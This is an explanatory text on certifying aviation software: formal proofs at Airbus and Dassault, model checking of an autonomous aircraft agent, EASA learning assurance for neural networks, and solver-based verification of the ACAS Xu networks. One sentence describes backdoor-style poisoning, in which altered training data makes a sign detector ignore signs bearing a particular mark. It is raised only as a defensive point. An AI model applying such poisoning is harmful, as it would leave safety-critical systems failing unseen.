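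### What Airbus and Dassault replaced

Airbus began moving proof tools from research to its software teams in 2001. On a critical A380 application, it used them in place of unit testing, in which testers run each small piece of a program separately. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, explain that this changed only the design phase and the unit checks in the development cycle. Airbus later used the method, which it calls unit proof, for parts of the critical software on the A350 and the A400M military transport.

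Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus certification specialist, describe a process in which an engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as a contract during detailed design. Another step produces the function in C. The proof tool extracts the data flow from the code, and an engineer compares it with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract, and the engineer analyses anything left unproved. A separate analysis of the machine code confirms that the compiler has preserved the result.

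People still read the contracts to check that each one gives a value for every output in every condition, and an independent reviewer searches the source for code that can't run. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it still tests whether the pieces work together, as well as timing and hardware behaviour.

Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with these extra checks, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after changing the software. Moy and Ledinot don't report how much effort was saved or how many errors each method found, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit was.

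Dassault Aviation experimented with proofs on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The units it analysed averaged about 50,000 lines of code. A few hundred properties had to hold even with abnormal inputs, and 90 per cent of them only required a value to stay within a range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of the properties, and theorem proving dealt with the rest.

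Dassault had never tested these properties because it considered such tests costly and inconclusive. Its control engineers justified them by hand, which took about a person-month per software release. Setting up the proofs took about as long, so one release brought no saving. Over five releases, the company would save about four person-months if rerunning the proofs took hardly any time and no major change to the algorithms forced the experts to start again.

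### The NASA case studies and wider use

Airbus and Dassault had specialists and years of practice. To help other companies, NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012. The resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies* by Cofer and Miller, applies all three methods to one example, a flight guidance system with two channels. Such a system compares the aircraft's position and speed with the crew's selections and calculates the pitch and roll needed to correct any difference.

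Cofer and Miller present three case studies, one each on theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. Each sets out the evidence that an applicant could submit for DO-178C's verification objectives, giving applicants and authorities a worked example of how to present a proof for certification. Cofer and Miller say that the studies don't represent a complete certification effort, so they can't show how an authority would respond, or whether proofs would cost less than tests on a whole project.

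Rockwell Collins had long used these methods. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* lists its work on several microprocessors, on the logic that switches a flight control system between modes, and on the software that manages cockpit display windows. Miller, Whalen and Cofer concluded from three industrial case studies in *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (2010) that formal verification can be effective on real systems when automated tools support it. Their tool translated the diagrams that engineers already draw into input for model checkers and theorem provers.

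Companies seldom publish their compliance documents, and there appears to be no public count of how many applicants claim DO-333 credit today. The best-documented case is still the A380, which DO-333 itself describes, according to the trade magazine *Military Embedded Systems*. The magazine also reports that Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, on the C-130J military transport from 1997, and that BAE Systems later proved critical properties of the same software during maintenance. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes an industrial collaboration to automate more of the proofs in Frama-C, the successor to the tool Airbus used on the A380. The known examples suggest that the authorities accept proof but that relatively few companies rely on it.

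### A software agent in the pilot's seat

All these proofs concern software that does a narrow job under a pilot's supervision. The same methods also work on software that decides what the aircraft should do next, provided that its rules are explicit. (Neural networks need different techniques.)

In *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues tested this at the University of Liverpool and a nearby engineering centre. They wrote a program called the Executive to take the pilot's place in a simulated unmanned aircraft. It chose the manoeuvres, and a conventional flight control system carried them out. The Executive had 23 plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of actions. When a sensor reported an aircraft approaching head-on, one plan stored the current phase of flight, switched to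 "emergency avoid" and sent the new phase to the flight control system. Another plan restored the old phase once the danger had passed.

The Executive also kept a database of "beliefs", meaning facts about the aircraft and its surroundings. Webster and colleagues stress that the word is a metaphor. The advantage is that engineers can write properties about what the database may contain and check whether they hold.

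The team had previously model-checked the agent against rules such as those on air traffic control clearances. This required modelling only the messages the agent might receive from the outside world, such as "clearance denied". A rule about distance needs more, because a message that an aircraft is approaching doesn't include its distance. The team therefore built a simple physical model with positions, headings and speeds, using a manoeuvre recorded in a flight simulator. In the manoeuvre, an intruder flew straight at the unmanned aircraft at the same height and never turned away. The sensor detected it at 20,000 feet, and the Executive ordered a turn to the right.

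The rule was that an aircraft must not fly "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". In logic, the team wrote:

□¬B(Executive, separationUnsafe)

This means that the Executive never holds the belief "separation unsafe". The model added that belief when the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. The translation needs care, because a programming mistake that kept the model from ever adding the belief would have made the property hold even in a collision.

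With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, there was only one possible flight, and the tool examined every step of it. The team then varied the range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, giving 1,001 cases, and the property held in all of them. The smallest separation was 944 feet with the shortest range and 1,129 feet with the longest. The cases covered only one kind of encounter and didn't include an intruder that was climbing or coming from the side, or two intruders at once.

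### What the flight simulation added

When the team flew the 20,000-foot case in the flight simulator, which modelled the aircraft's motion in much more detail, the two aircraft passed 820 feet apart, 309 feet closer than the model checker had calculated. In the simple model, the aircraft changed heading by 10.6 degrees instantly, but the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second and took about 13 seconds, during which the intruder kept getting closer.

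Further model checking would not have exposed this error, because every case contained the same impossible turn. The team put the measured turn rate into the model, which reduced the separation to 929 feet. They then checked the property again for all the sensor ranges, and it still held.

The conclusion held because the margin was large. If the rule had required 900 feet, both the original and the corrected model would have passed with a 20,000-foot sensor range, but the simulated aircraft would have broken it. The corrected model still overstated the distance by 109 feet, which Webster and colleagues don't explain.

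Model checking, in turn, made up for a weakness of the simulation. The reported simulator result was for a single sensor range, so it did not cover an aircraft whose sensor had lost some of its reach. The model checker covered the other thousand cases and would have shown the steps leading to any violation. However, all the corrections to the numbers were made to the model, based on the simulator. Nobody compared the simulator with a real aircraft, so its accuracy is a further assumption.

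### Judgements left to people

The 500-foot rule lists people, vessels, vehicles and structures, but not aircraft. Webster and colleagues applied it to two aircraft in flight, which may be sensible, but the authority would have to accept that interpretation. An authority might also decide that 500 feet is far too close for two aircraft meeting head-on. The proof would be equally valid for a badly chosen distance, just as a proof of the MCAS code would have succeeded on the 737 MAX. Writing a requirement in logic can expose a gap or a contradiction, but only someone who understands flying can notice that a clear and consistent requirement is dangerous.

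Measurement can partly establish whether the model matches the aircraft, as the simulator showed, but somebody has to decide when the match is close enough. In a later paper from the same group, *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues argue that no finite model can accurately describe the real world, so any simplified version is likely to be wrong somewhere and will need refining. They add that the aircraft and its surroundings will change after certification. If dirt on the lens cuts the sensor's range to 15,000 feet, the aircraft is outside the range covered by the Liverpool proof, even though its software hasn't changed since approval. The applicant has to decide which assumptions could stop being true in service and how anyone would find out.

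Trust in the tool depends on its record, its qualification and whether a separate program has checked its proofs. An engineer can plant errors in the code to see whether the tool finds them, or repeat an important proof with a tool from another developer. Two tools may still share a mistake, for example by treating computer arithmetic as exact when the aircraft's processor rounds its results. The authority therefore has to judge how much testing to require alongside the proof, with little data on how often proofs turn out to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained about this lack of data.

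## Checking a component that was trained on data

The reviews and proofs described so far begin with code that somebody wrote to meet a requirement. In a neural network, the code does little more than multiply and add. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers the code multiplies by. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples.

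Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a typical case, an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. If it finds one, the system warns the crew.

No requirement traces to any of the network's weights, and a single photograph exercises every neuron, so neither traceability nor coverage can show whether the network would recognise a sign in the rain. A reviewer can still check that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but a network that can't recognise signs could pass the same check.

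The requirements are also harder to write. Nobody can describe in words every way a sign can look through a camera, so the training images serve as part of the requirements. Leaving out images of signs at dusk is much like leaving out a written requirement. Reviewers therefore have to examine the data as carefully as the written requirements and code.

### The W-shaped process

EASA designed learning assurance to replace the missing checks. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance uses a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, a team trains a model and tests it on ordinary computers. In the second, the team moves the model to the aircraft's computer and tests it again. Conventional standards still cover the system requirements at the start and the system tests at the end.

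The W-shaped development process came out of a ten-month study by EASA and Daedalean that ended in March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second study, on traffic detection, that examined the steps the first had left open.

| Step | What people inspect | What engineers measure |
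|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the list of conditions and their ranges is right and complete | The range and distribution of each condition |
| Data requirements | Whether the rules on origin, accuracy, labelling and independence suit the assurance level | Nothing yet: this step sets the limits for later measurements |
| Collection and labelling | Where the data came from, how annotators labelled them and what engineers removed | Coverage of the domain, labelling errors, overlap between data sets |
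| Training | The choice of model, learning algorithm and settings | Errors on the training and validation data, variation between training runs |
| Model verification | The causes of errors, and whether the tests cover every requirement | Errors on the test data, effects of noise, bad weather and unfamiliar inputs |
| Implementation | Each conversion or simplification of the model | Changes in the model's output, compared with an agreed tolerance |
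| Verification on the target | Differences between the training computer and the aircraft's, and whether all earlier checks are complete | Errors on the same test data, running time, memory use, performance with the real sensors |

### Describing the conditions

EASA asks for two descriptions of the operating conditions. The operational domain applies to the whole system and might include taxiing by day or night at up to 30 knots. The operational design domain applies only to the learned component and adds conditions that affect it directly, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. Its ranges may be narrower than the operational domain's, for example if the network performs badly in heavy snow, or occasionally wider, because training on extra conditions can improve performance.

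The car industry calls the description of the whole system the "operational design domain", so the term can mean different things in car and aviation documents. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out this difference in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. They also note that EASA doesn't tell applicants how to write either description, and they propose a set of tables for doing so. Using the tables for a collision-avoidance system produced a more detailed description than earlier ones of the same use. A detailed description can still be incomplete, so EASA wants specialists in both the aircraft system and machine learning to review it.

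### Reviewing the data

The most important properties of the data are completeness and representativeness. Complete data cover the whole operational design domain, and in representative data, conditions appear about as often as they will in service. These two requirements can conflict. If fog occurs in 1 per cent of taxi operations, a representative set of 30,000 images contains only 300 with fog, which may be too few to test the network properly in fog.

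One way to check completeness is to divide each condition into bands and count the images in every combination. With ten conditions and five bands each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million, and most will be empty in any realistic data set. For performance testing, EASA asks for coverage of every pair of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of bands, or 1,125 in total. A team can collect images for all of these, but it may still miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet surface and a dirty lens.

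The European research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) looked for better ways to assess whether data is complete. One method compresses the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot, where gaps and dense clusters may reveal missing or overrepresented cases. Another measures how similar the training and test data are. According to EASA, the project concluded that completeness has to be assessed case by case with several methods, and that this usually takes extensive expert work and judgement.

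Standard statistical tests can show whether simple quantities, such as brightness or time of day, match the expected distribution, but they can't do this for everything that might appear behind a sign. The first Daedalean study suggested building a separate program to estimate how likely it is that a set of images belongs to the expected conditions. Engineers would check that it gives high probabilities for suitable images and low ones for unsuitable images, which wouldn't require labeling the images.

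People also introduce errors. An annotator may overlook a distant sign, and the training program then penalises the network for finding it. An engineer may delete dark images as faulty when they show what the camera will see at night. EASA requires applicants to be able to trace each data set to its source and reproduce every change, so a reviewer can recover the deleted images and question the decision.

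### Keeping the test data separate

The team divides its data into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set to measure how well the chosen version performs. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data with the other two, though EASA may relax this for less critical functions.

Using the test set to choose between versions makes the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each miss a sign in 10 per cent of images, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If the networks' errors are independent, the lowest measured miss rate will probably be about 8.2 per cent by chance alone. The team would then report 8.2 per cent for a network whose true miss rate is 10 per cent. Cima and colleagues accept that a team may test several models on the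 same set, but only under careful control. EASA warns that a team may need a new test set if it changes the data or the training because of poor test results.

A reviewer can't tell by examining the finished network whether the test set influenced its development. The evidence is in the records of who used the test set, when, and what they changed afterwards.

### Training the model and moving it to the aircraft

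During training, reviewers check whether the team had reasons for its choices and whether it can repeat the result. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. The first Daedalean study also identified labelling errors, noise and replaced data points as sources of instability. If small changes like these produce very different networks, a good test result may depend heavily on luck.

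The trained model then has to fit on the aircraft's computer. Engineers remove parts used only for training, convert the file to another format and perhaps store the weights with fewer digits. They repeat the test on the converted model and explain any difference in the results. If a simplification changes the model's behaviour, EASA treats it as part of training, so the team must verify the simplified model before moving it to the aircraft's computer.

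Developers can follow DO-178C for the software that runs the model. The hardware is more difficult because neural networks often run on graphics processors, and existing guidance doesn't cover some of these processors' features, including complicated interference between tasks. EASA says these processors need their own guidance.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai derives the sign detector's required accuracy from the safety assessment, which rates a faulty alert as minor because the crew should see the sign anyway. This rating allows one faulty alert per thousand flight hours. The detector gets only part of that allowance because other equipment can also fail. With the aircraft passing two signs on an average flight, the resulting limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

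The system doesn't rely on a single image. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more. If each image fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a missed sign is:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

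C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images fail. With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms bring the total to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The total reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of no more than 0.1 per image in testing, which leaves some margin.

On these assumptions, a network that fails on one image in ten can be part of a system that misses only one sign in 20,000. The result depends on the method and the threshold. An earlier analysis of the same system used a less exact formula, required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19.

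It depends even more on the images failing independently. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably also hide the sign in the next, taken a fraction of a second later. In the extreme case, all 12 images succeed or fail together, and the system misses one sign in ten. That is 500 times the limit, even though the network meets its requirement for single images.

Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent, but argues that engineers may assume independence when setting the requirement, provided they don't assume it when checking that the system meets it. This is reasonable only if they also test the whole system on real sequences of images, which Pai requires. The per-image figure is a useful design target but can't show that the system is safe. The analysis also leaves out false alarms and objects that resemble No Entry signs, and Pai says the requirements are too optimistic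 without them.

### How many samples a test needs

Suppose an applicant wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a detector's error rate is below 10⁻⁴. The formula is the one for failure-free flight hours, with samples in place of hours. If the test produces no errors, the number of samples, n, must satisfy:

(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 29,956

The applicant needs about 30,000 independent samples without an error. One error would raise the number to about 47,000.

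A camera that takes 30 images per second records 30,000 in less than 17 minutes. But those images might show only a few signs at one airport, in the same weather and through the same lens. Such images provide very little evidence of how the detector would perform elsewhere.

A standard approximation from survey statistics estimates how much the repetition reduces the information in the images. If n images come in groups of m and the correlation within each group is ρ, the effective number of independent images is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 12 images per sign and a correlation of 0.9, 30,000 images provide only as much information as about 2,750 independent ones. An error-free test would then support a claimed error rate of about 10⁻³, ten times the intended rate. This estimate is still optimistic because it treats repeated approaches to the same sign as independent.

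Counting whole approaches to a sign is often better than counting individual images. To show directly that the braking system misses no more than one sign in 5,000, an applicant needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights. This is a lot of work, but it tests the safety requirement without assuming anything about consecutive images. The approaches still have to cover different airports, seasons and cameras in realistic proportions.

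### Generalisation bounds and robustness

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data used in training. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, which is a mathematical limit on the difference between the two. The bound holds with a stated probability and only for new data drawn from the same distribution. One well-known version is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n]

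Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a type of model as the largest number of examples it could label in every possible way. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more flexible model.

For a large network, the bound can be almost useless. With d equal to one million and ten million training images, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.55. A network with no errors in training could be wrong on more than half of new images and still satisfy the bound. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would require about 124 billion images. The first Daedalean study also concluded that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

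A separate test set gives a much better bound because the bound no longer depends on the model's flexibility. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images are enough to keep the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. This 1.2-point margin is half the distance between his test limit of 0.1 and the point where the system would break its safety limit. Like all such calculations, this one assumes that the test images represent service conditions.

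Robustness is how well the network performs when its input is disturbed. To test it, engineers add sensor noise, fog or snow, try images from outside the operational design domain, and search for small changes that make the network fail. Formal methods can help with the search, but EASA describes them as limited to local evaluations so far. In 2024 the agency was still relying on MLEAP to refine its guidance on robustness and generalisation bounds.

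Researchers usually report robustness separately from ordinary accuracy. Pai proposes combining them, because a missed sign is equally unsafe whether the cause is poor generalisation or a dirty lens. The applicant would include abnormal inputs in the operational design domain and divide a single error allowance between the two causes. This would prevent a team from reporting excellent accuracy on clean images while leaving dirty ones out of the safety calculation. It would also require an estimate of how often lenses get dirty.

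### Judging the process or the product

The FAA thinks the draft standard ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process, and it has suggested what to examine in the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has described six engineering characteristics to industry. Applicants would set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question for the sign detector |
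|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | Does the network mark the sign in the right place? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | What happens when it sees a road sign beyond the airport fence? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | In what share of new images does it miss the sign? |
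| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How sure can engineers be of the measured miss rate? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Does a little blur make the sign disappear? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the images include wet taxiways at night? |

There are good reasons to judge the trained network itself, because it is what flies and a careful team can still produce a bad one. Nobody has the decades of service experience needed to show that a particular way of training networks leads to safe aircraft. At level C and below, testing can in principle show whether a network meets the target error rate, so the authority doesn't have to infer that rate from the quality of the paperwork.

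Process evidence is most clearly needed for the test data. A measured error rate means little if the team chose its best network on the test set, if neighbouring video frames ended up in both the training and test sets, or if annotators copied labels from the network they were supposed to check. None of these mistakes is visible in the deployed model. At least four of the six characteristics depend on data whose history an auditor has to check.

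Training records are less important when a large, independent test can measure the required error rate. EASA partly accepts this in its guidance. An applicant may use another company's ready-made model and rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training evidence, if it is adequate. The applicant still has to prepare test data for its own use of the model.

Training records matter more when the dangerous failure is too rare for a test to find. For example, someone might have altered the training data so that the network ignores signs with a particular mark. An ordinary test set would probably contain no signs with that mark, so the network would pass. Restricting who can change the data offers some protection.

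The disagreement is partly about emphasis. EASA's objectives already include performance, stability and robustness tests on the deployed model, and the FAA can't interpret its six measurements without knowing where the data came from.

### Explanations for reviewers

EASA distinguishes the explanations a pilot needs during a flight from those engineers, authorities and accident investigators need before or after it. The second group needs to know what in the input led to the output. A common tool is a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result.

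Suppose every airport in the data paints a yellow line in front of its No Entry signs. A network could learn to detect the line instead of the sign and still score well in testing. A heatmap that highlights the ground instead of the sign would make a reviewer suspicious. The team could then test the network on images that show only the sign or only the line.

The heatmap gives the reviewer an idea to test, but it doesn't prove what the network has learned. A highlighted sign is weak reassurance, because the network might be responding to the sign's red colour and would then react the same way to a red fire extinguisher. EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the agency expects extra safety measures where full insight isn't possible.

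### Recording data and watching for drift

EASA wants learned systems to record data in service so that the applicant can monitor performance and keep the safety assessment up to date, and to help investigators after an accident. Monitoring is necessary because conditions change. For example, an airport may install brighter signs, a lens may get scratched, or an airline may start flying to places with more snow. Engineers call the resulting mismatch between the model and its surroundings drift.

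A small drift can have a large effect. If the sign detector's miss rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent per image, then by Pai's formula missed signs rise from about one in 20,000 to one in 1,500. The system would then be at more than three times its safety limit. Pai notes that the calculation holds only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

The detector can't report the signs it has missed, so people have to look for them in the recordings. A sample of 400 independent, labelled images would usually reveal a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 15 per cent. Waiting for the system itself to miss a sign would take much longer, and the crew might not notice that an alert was missing. Engineers can also compare the brightness or contrast of recent images with the original data. This needs no labels, but it shows only whether conditions have changed, not whether the network performs worse.

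### When a change reopens the approval

EASA's guidance on reusing an approved model describes four kinds of change. In each case, the applicant can keep some of the earlier evidence but has to produce the rest again.

| Change | Example | Evidence the applicant can mostly keep | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Using the function at another airport | Data quality rules, choice of model and training settings | Data for the new conditions, training results, verification, implementation |
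| Application | Using an aircraft detector to find drones | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Development environment | Updating the training software | Operational design domain and collected data | Training, verification, implementation |
| Aircraft computer | Moving the model to a new processor | Operational design domain, data, training and model verification | Implementation and verification on the target |

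After any of these changes, the applicant must also confirm again that the data were suitable and that the verification is complete.

The four cases do not include retraining the same model on newer data, the obvious response to drift, but an applicant can infer from the table what to expect. Updating the training software means repeating the training and verification even if the data stay the same. New data would add collection, labelling and data review. Under the guidance, nearly all the learning assurance objectives apply to transfer learning, in which a team retrains an existing model for a new or related task. An applicant would therefore be unwise to treat retraining as a minor software update.

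Retraining can also make the network worse at something it used to do well. A network that learns to recognise the brighter signs may start missing the old ones, so the team has to test both. If the team adds images of the missed signs to the training set, it needs new images to show that the problem is fixed.

This may take months, and the drift continues in the meantime. The operator can restrict the function until the new network is approved, for example by telling crews not to rely on the alerts at airports with the new signs. That works for the braking system because the pilots are still looking out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot would have to avoid those airports or use another way of detecting the signs.

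## Proving properties of neural networks

A proof about a trained network can cover inputs that fall between test samples. Because the network does little more than multiply and add, engineers can write it as equations and give them to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them.

### How a solver searches a network

Each node in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function, the ReLU, or max(0, x), leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The node is called active in the first case and inactive in the second.

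To check a property, an engineer gives the solver the range of allowed inputs, the network's equations and the opposite of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy all three, they include an input that breaks the property, called a counterexample. If it establishes that no such values exist, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before determining whether the property holds.

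A tiny network shows the method. It resembles the worked example in the paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), *Reluplex*, and has one input, x, two ReLU nodes, a and b, and one output, y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The solver therefore looks for a case with y > 1. Each node is either active or inactive, so there are four combinations:

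- If only a is active, y equals x, which can't exceed 1.
- If only b is active, y equals −x, which can't exceed 1 either.
- If both are active or both are inactive, x must be 0, and so must y.

None of these combinations allows y > 1, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.8, the first combination would produce a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

Within each combination the equations are linear, and the simplex method, a long-established technique, solves them quickly. But the number of combinations doubles with every node, so a network with 300 ReLU nodes has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

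Reluplex, the solver built by Katz and colleagues, delays splitting a node into its active and inactive cases. It lets the node's input and output disagree for a while, then adjusts the values to repair the disagreement, and splits the node only after five repairs. It also narrows the range of each value as it works, and can ignore a node's inactive case once the range shows that the node's total is always positive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the nodes settled all the others. This finding comes from experience, though, and according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

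### Calculating bounds instead

Bound propagation avoids the combinations by passing ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. It is a form of abstract interpretation, the method that Dassault used on its flight-control software. In the tiny network, x lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, which needs a limit of 1. The property is true, but the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be large at the same time.

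Better bounds on a and b depend on the input x. Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting the problem into cases.

When even these bounds are too loose, the solver can split the problem into pieces. If x lies between 0 and 1, b is always zero, and in the other half a is always zero, so simple ranges are enough for each. Solvers that use this "branch and bound" approach calculate bounds for each piece and split further only the pieces that this quick calculation fails to prove.

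### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance, direction and relative heading of another aircraft (the intruder), both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It scores five possible pieces of advice and selects the one with the lowest score. The five are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

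Developers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. According to the engineering software company MathWorks, each network covers one combination of nine values for the time until loss of separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers.

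The developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but as Katz and colleagues point out, no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the points tried. One requirement they checked was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. With R for the range of inputs that counts as "directly ahead", and y for the scores, this becomes:

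for every x in R: y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in R for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the four turns. This condition consists of four simple inequalities, which Reluplex can handle directly. But someone still has to choose the distances, angles and speeds that define R. If R is too narrow, the proof leaves out encounters that a pilot would describe in the same words.

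The 2017 results covered ten properties:

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | 84 proofs | 11 hours |
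| Advice is consistent in a particular region (four properties) | 1 for each property | 4 proofs | 89 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | Not reported |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex was a large advance at the time. Earlier tools had handled networks about a tenth the size of those it handled. In a test on eight simpler queries, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

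The counterexamples needed human judgement. The 35 networks that broke the second requirement tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. The developers decided this was acceptable, in effect judging the requirement too strict. In the last row, the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. A solver returns both kinds of counterexample as a list of numbers, which doesn't show whether to change the network or the requirement. An auditor would want the reason for such a decision recorded, because relaxing requirements until the proofs succeed would defeat their purpose.

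Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the advice. For one of their five test points, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove this when each input could vary by 0.01 on the network's internal scale. Widening the variation to 0.1 raised the time to four hours. Proofs over small neighbourhoods can therefore be quick even when a proof over the whole operating range is not feasible.

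### What solvers can do now

Researchers compare solvers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest full results. A seventh competition was due in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), but no report of its results appears to be available.

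ACAS Xu has become one of the easier tests. The 2025 competition used 186 combinations of network and property, including the ten properties from 2017, and allowed 116 seconds for each. The original runs had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems across the main set of tests, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools are converging on the same method, which combines linear bounds of the kind shown above with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Work on exact search in the style of Reluplex continues, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, the type widely used for images.

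The tests now include far larger networks, one of them an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Larger networks are not necessarily harder to verify, however, because the properties tested on them are much narrower. Some of the properties for that classifier cover changes to only a single pixel. A proof about a network with millions of parameters may therefore establish much less about its behaviour than Katz and colleagues proved about ACAS Xu.

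Solvers also make mistakes. In the main 2025 results, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, 62 times in all. Most of these errors came from one tool that samples the network and offers no guarantee that its "proofs" are sound. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also include networks with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these networks reveals a bug. An applicant could use the same tests as part of the case for trusting a tool, although a tool that passes may still have other faults.

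### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ACAS Xu properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the network gives advice repeatedly, and each output affects the next input because the aircraft turns in response. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) lists the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verifying such a system. For example, a network could give reasonable advice at every step and still alternate between left and right until the aircraft collide.

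Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined two calculations. A network solver found which advice was possible in each region, and a second method tracked every way the aircraft could then move within set limits. The method can include pilot delay and sensor error. When they loosened the limits on aircraft motion, some encounters became potentially unsafe, so the guarantee depends on how well those limits describe real aircraft.

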